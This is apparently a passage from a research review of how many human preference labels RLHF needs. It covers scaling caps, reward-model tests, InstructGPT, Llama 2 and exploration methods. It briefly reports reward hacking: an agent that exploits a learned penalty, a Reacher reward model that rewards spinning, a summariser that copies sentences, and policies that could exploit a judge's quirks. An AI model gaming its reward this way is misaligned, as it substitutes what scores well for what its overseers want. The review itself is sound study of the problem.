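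Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. Suppose that the quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of m random responses is then about σ√(2 ln m) above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so even a perfect learner can't use them to find anything better than the best of 2M. This caps the gain at

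σ √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence that the policy may use up and p is the share of responses that suit a given prompt. If p = 1 and K is large, the cap is 3.9σ for 1,000 comparisons and 5.4σ for a million. A thousand times as many labels raise it by only 38 per cent.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and between 600 and 300,000 scripted labels. The peak in true quality on new prompts closely followed the square root of ln M. On that curve, going from 6,000 to 60,000 labels adds 87 per cent as much as going from 600 to 6,000. The pattern still held, though less closely, when a third of the labels were wrong. For the smallest reward model, plain ln M fitted equally well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse. The researchers added labels by adding prompts,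 with 300 comparisons for each, so 600 labels covered only two prompts. The curve may look different if a project spreads its labels over more prompts.

Zhu and colleagues' result, that halving the error takes four times the labels, is about the distance to the best policy in a problem with fixed features. Aouad and colleagues' result seems much bleaker, but it is about the gain over the starting policy when a better response always exists and each further improvement is rarer than the last.

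The formula also indicates that the divergence K, which measures how hard the policy is optimised, should grow in step with ln(pM). With best-of-n, a project with twice as many labels can choose among roughly twice as many responses before the reward model's errors outweigh the gains. Since p is unknown, the project has to find the right number of responses for its first batch of labels by experiment.

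The usual way to stop in time is to penalize divergence. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty improved true quality no more than ending training early did, though they caution that the result may depend on their settings. Tien and colleagues added a penalty, estimated by another network, for departing from the labelled behaviour, but performance got worse because the agent exploited the penalty too.

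### What to measure besides label accuracy

A reward model can predict held-out labels accurately and still give a bad policy, though low accuracy can be enough to reject it. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same held-out loss are equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and number of labels, but all the responses in that test came from the same starting policy. In Tien and colleagues' experiments with imperfect scripted judges, reward models with 99.5 per cent accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5 per cent accuracy trained on fewer labels.

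A more informative test uses new labels on the trained agent's own behaviour. People compare clips of the agent with clips of behaviour known to be good, and the researcher checks whether the reward model agrees with them. The Reacher model would have failed this test immediately, because it scored spinning far above reaching. Kazantzidis and colleagues measured seven seconds per comparison, so twenty comparisons would take under three minutes.

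The KL divergence between the behaviour in the labelled clips and the agent's current behaviour can be measured without labels. Tien and colleagues found that it was larger when irrelevant inputs or noisy labels had spoiled the reward. A large value shows that the old labels give little information about what the agent is doing now. It doesn't prove that the agent has failed, since an agent that discovers a better way to move will also behave differently from the labelled clips.

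On benchmarks, researchers have the true reward and can compare the learned one with it directly. EPIC, a measure from 2020, does this while ignoring certain differences that can't change which policy is best. The result depends on the behaviour used for the comparison. Tien and colleagues' rewards from noisy labels looked closer to the true reward than those from perfect labels when compared on the behaviour in the labelled clips. They were further from it on the trained agents' behaviour, which matched the agents' poor performance.

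A reward that will be reused also has to pass the retraining test with several new agents, because results in McKinney and colleagues' grid task varied so much that one success could easily have been luck.

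## Language models: from thousands of labels to millions, and back

Language models have received by far the largest label budgets, although the training loop is nearly the one that taught Hopper its backflip. A prompt and a response take the place of a clip. People compare responses to the same prompt, so both options start from the same situation, which the clips of 2017 usually did not. The reward model gives one reward, r, to the whole response instead of one to each step. The policy then trains on

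R = r(x, y) − β ln(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x))

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy and ρ the model it started from. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If β is 0.1 and a response has become ten times as likely as it was at the start, it loses 0.23 of reward. Averaged over responses, the penalty is β times the KL divergence, and it keeps the policy near the kind of text that the reward model has seen in its labels. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and its relatives skip the reward model and adjust the policy itself, so that preferred responses gain probability relative to rejected ones.

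### Five thousand labels for a style

In 2019, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* applied this loop to a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters. For the style tasks, the model continued a passage from a book by about a sentence, and people picked the most cheerful or most vividly descriptive of four continuations. People preferred text from models trained on 5,000 of these labels to the original model's text for 88 per cent of passages in the cheerful task and 86 per cent in the descriptive one. Models trained on 20,000 labels were hardly better, winning 52 and 53 per cent of comparisons with the 5,000-label models.

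Each of these labels is a choice among four options, so it can carry two bits of information, compared with at most one for a strict choice between two. The pretrained model had probably also learned to tell cheerful prose from gloomy prose, so the labels only had to show which people wanted. The standard for success was also low. When a program replaced people as the judge of cheerfulness, a smaller GPT-2 model needed 20,000 to 60,000 labels to come close to one trained directly on the program's scores.

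Summarisation took more labels and gave worse results. With 60,000 labels, people preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96 per cent of Reddit posts and 84 per cent of news articles, but they preferred the first three sentences of the text to the model's summaries. The model had learned to copy whole sentences, which it did 71 per cent of the time on Reddit and 98 per cent on news. Labellers had been told to penalise inaccuracy but had not been told to penalise copying, and copied sentences are quick to check. More labels didn't clearly help. On Reddit, people preferred the summaries of a model trained on 30,000 labels to those of the 60,000-label model for 60 per cent of posts, though training runs varied so much that this may be noise.

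The researchers blamed the labels as much as the model. On four-way choices between Reddit summaries, they agreed with the hired labellers only 46 per cent of the time and with each other about 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 25 per cent. Labelling online made this harder to fix, because by the time a check exposed a careless worker, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers. Summaries from online training still beat those from offline training about two thirds of the time, though online training made no difference for style. As a compromise, the researchers proposed collecting labels in large batches, with a round of training between them.

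### Better labels, then more of them

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected comparisons in batches and supervised the labellers much more closely, training them, answering their questions in a chat room and checking their work throughout. On two-way comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other. The study used 64,832 comparisons, barely more than in 2019. This time, people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the Reddit authors' own in 61 per cent of cases. For a model ten times as large that had only been trained to imitate the authors' summaries, the figure was 43 per cent. The policies were larger than in 2019 and had already been trained on human summaries, so better labels don't account for all of the improvement.

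Stiennon and colleagues report that this careful labelling took thousands of hours. Even 2,000 hours would be nearly two minutes per comparison, while comparing clips in the 2017 work took 3 to 5 seconds. Between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, each doubling of the number of labels raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out labels by about 1.1 percentage points, so eight times the labels added roughly three points. Doubling the size of the reward model added 1.8 points without any new labels.

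InstructGPT widened the task from summaries to almost anything that OpenAI's customers typed. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. The reward model's training set had 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four gives 6 comparisons and a ranking of nine gives 36, so the set held between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. That count overstates the information in the data, because comparisons from the same ranking aren't independent, and the 36 from a ranking of nine carry at most 18.5 bits. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. Keeping the comparisons from each prompt together solved the problem.

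In 85 per cent of comparisons, labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, which also had 175 billion parameters. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with only 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3. Part of this improvement came from training the model to imitate example answers to 13,000 prompts, before any ranking. Contractors who had supplied no training labels liked InstructGPT about as much as those who had, so the model hadn't just learned its own labellers' preferences.

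A year later, Meta collected far more comparisons. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 1,418,091 human comparisons for the company's chat models. At two minutes each, these would take 47,000 hours, or more than twenty years of full-time work, and the annotators also wrote the prompts. Meta collected the labels in weekly batches. Before training each new version, it gathered comparisons of the latest version's responses to keep the reward model accurate on them.

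With these labels, Meta's largest model roughly drew with ChatGPT, winning 36 per cent of comparisons and tying 31.5 per cent on about 4,000 prompts, none of them about coding or reasoning. ChatGPT is a far stronger baseline than an untrained model, so this result is better than it looks. The reward model's accuracy was still rising with the last batches of labels, but it predicted only 63 per cent of held-out helpfulness labels. It was right on 81 per cent of pairs where the annotator had called one response significantly better, and on 55 per cent where the difference was negligible or the annotator was unsure. The low average implies that close pairs were common, and each close pair provides little information.

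### What a small budget buys now

Most academic groups work with far fewer labels. The MultiPref dataset, which *ResponseRank* (2025) uses to study how to learn more from each label, has 9,846 comparisons once very long texts are removed. Four people judged each comparison, two of them experts with a graduate degree in the subject, and 26 per cent of their judgements were ties.

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, examined what a fixed labelling budget buys. They priced a human comparison at $1.30 and trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on existing labels. For helpfulness, 76 to 769 comparisons ($100 to $1,000) changed the models' performance little. With 10,000 comparisons ($13,000), the models became competitive with ones trained on a few hundred dollars' worth of AI-labelled pairs. For summaries, the models trained on human comparisons did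 not catch up at any budget tested.

One of the three models, Qwen-2.5-7B, could already summarise, and training on a few labels made it worse. An AI judge preferred its summaries to the reference ones 41 per cent of the time before training, 20 per cent after 230 comparisons, 42 per cent after 6,000 and 53 per cent after 12,000. The labels may not have caused the drop. Before using the comparisons, Banerjee and colleagues trained each model to imitate the preferred responses, and these summaries came from the 2020 study. A modern model may lose skill by copying older text, however accurately people ranked it. This training step also means that the experiment compares two sets of responses as well as two sources of labels.

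### More prompts are not more labels

Standard methods can also stop benefiting from more data for reasons unrelated to the label budget. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200,000 prompts and trained a 9-billion-parameter model on them against a fixed reward model. The predicted reward rose steadily, but scores on mathematics and programming tests rose quickly at first and then almost stopped improving. Generating four responses to each prompt instead of one helped, but going from four to sixteen added little.

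Those prompts carried no new labels, so the result concerns how far a policy can improve on one reward model. The reward model did improve when Hou and colleagues gave it more data. They used 11,000 mathematics questions with up to 40 solutions per question, each labelled correct or incorrect. Adding questions helped more than adding solutions to the same questions, and the gain from more questions was nearly linear. It is less clear whether the same holds for people's preferences, because correctness is a much cleaner label.

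*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found a similar result in policy training. Raising the share of newly collected training prompts from 10 per cent to 20 or 50 per cent lowered overall performance, which the researchers attributed to a shortage of good prompts.

### Fewer than 20,000 labels in place of 200,000

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, cite Hou and colleagues as evidence that much more preference data brings only insignificant gains. That reads too much into an experiment on prompts, but the question they take from it is a good one: would a different algorithm make better use of more labels? The researchers, at Google DeepMind, started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had learned from example answers but not from preferences. They had 200,000 training prompts, asked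 for one comparison per prompt, and collected the answers in batches of 64. They compared four methods:

| Method | Source of the responses | When the models train | Pair that the judge sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Once, after all the labels | Random |
| Periodic | Latest retrained model | From scratch, every 25,600 labels | Random |
| Online | Current policy | After every 64 labels | Random two of 16 responses |
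| Online with exploration | Current policy | After every 64 labels | The most informative two of 16 |

All four use a reward model. The researchers also tried online methods without one, which did better than offline training but much worse than the online method in the table.

During policy training, the reward model predicts the probability p that one response would beat another. The first response gets a signal of p − ½. A positive signal makes a response more likely, and a negative signal makes it less likely. If p = 0.8, the first response gets +0.3 and the second gets −0.3. Earlier online algorithms of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse, and going back to an earlier copy of the policy avoided it, but both reduced performance.

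Asghari and colleagues instead add a small positive number ε, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every signal. If ε were 0.01, the two signals would be +0.31 and −0.29. This plausibly works because the original signals cancel, so training discourages one response as strongly as it encourages the other. The probability taken from the worse response can then end up on text that nobody has judged. The nudge adds a slight net pull towards responses the model already produces. The penalty for drifting also differs. It keeps the policy close to a moving average of its own recent versions, so the policy can move far from the starting model if it does so gradually.

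For exploration, the researchers attach 100 small extra heads to the reward model. Each head adds the outputs of two small networks to the main reward estimate. One network learns from the labels, and the other keeps its random starting weights. With training, the heads' estimates converge on responses like those already judged, but the random networks keep them different on unfamiliar ones. Together the heads increase the size of the model by well under 5 per cent. Sixteen responses form 120 pairs, and the judge sees the pair on which the heads' predicted probabilities vary most. The 2017 method also used ensemble disagreement, but with three full networks instead of 100 small heads.

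One prompt asked for the sentiment of a remark about water in vegetables, without an explanation. The pair of responses with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, so choosing between them provides no useful information. The pair with the most disagreement was "positive" and "Neutral".

Online training with exploration needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training on 200,000. At $1.30 a comparison, that is less than $26,000 instead of $260,000. Periodic and ordinary online training also did much better than offline training. This may be because all three methods draw later responses from improved versions of the starting model, whereas the cap that Aouad and colleagues put on the gain from a given number of labels applies when all the responses come from the starting model itself.

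The paper also gives a much larger figure, a 1,000-fold gain at a million labels, but that is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

to each method, where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants, and extended both curves. The comparison at a million labels requires the offline curve to hold up to a billion, 5,000 times as many labels as there were training prompts. A gain that grows from tenfold to 1,000-fold also implies that b is about twice as large with exploration as without it, and a small error in either exponent would change the answer enormously. The tenfold figure comes from the experiment itself and deserves much more confidence.

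The choices in that experiment were also simulated. They came from a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and trained on real human feedback. Its preferences were therefore more complicated than the 9-billion-parameter policy could easily represent. But its answers were sampled from the logistic formula that the learner also assumed, much as in the experiments of Wilson and colleagues in 2012. The same reward model was used to calculate the final win rates, so a policy that exploited one of its quirks would have scored well. The paper also omits some details needed to reproduce the result.

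### Other online methods, and the missing people

Asghari and colleagues put the savings from earlier active methods for language models at two- to fivefold, on a narrower range of prompts. Newer ones have mostly made small improvements on each other. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduce DEPO, which adds an exploration bonus to DPO. It describes the difference between two responses by a list of 512 numbers, ψ, and sets the bonus in proportion to

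√(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ)

where the matrix V accumulates the differences in all earlier comparisons. The bonus is large for a kind of difference that people have rarely judged. In the simplest case, with V starting at 1 and every ψ of length 1 in the same direction, three comparisons halve it and 99 reduce it to a tenth.

After three rounds of training on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, DEPO won 74.1 per cent of comparisons with the starting model on prompts like those in training. Plain DPO won 72.5 per cent, and two earlier exploration methods, XPO and POPO, scored in between. Plain DPO rose from 62.4 per cent after its first round, so further rounds of fresh labels raised the win rate far more than DEPO's exploration bonus did. On easy programming problems, DEPO solved 62.5 per cent and DPO 57.6 per cent. A reward model supplied the labels for the general tasks, and the programming labels favoured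 whichever program passed more tests.

DEPO also did better when both responses came from the current policy than when one came from the previous round and the other from the starting model. This fits Li and Yan's warning against always comparing with the starting model, but the test didn't include their remedy, which is to pair the current policy with the previous round's.

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) selects comparisons in advance. In one test it chooses 175 from a pool of 1,000 prompts, and in another it draws on 160,800 stored pairs from Anthropic's public dataset, with GPT-4.1 judging the trained models. Stored human labels, like those in *ResponseRank*, contain real mistakes and disagreements, but they don't cover responses a model has just written, and online exploration depends on getting labels for those.

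None of these recent experiments therefore had people answering new queries while the policy trained. The 2019 team did, but gave it up because they couldn't check the labels quickly enough. Asghari and colleagues' method would need even faster checks. If 40 contractors, as many as worked on InstructGPT, took two minutes per comparison, they would finish a batch of 64 about every three minutes and all 20,000 labels in 17 hours. The reward model would train on each batch before the next one began.
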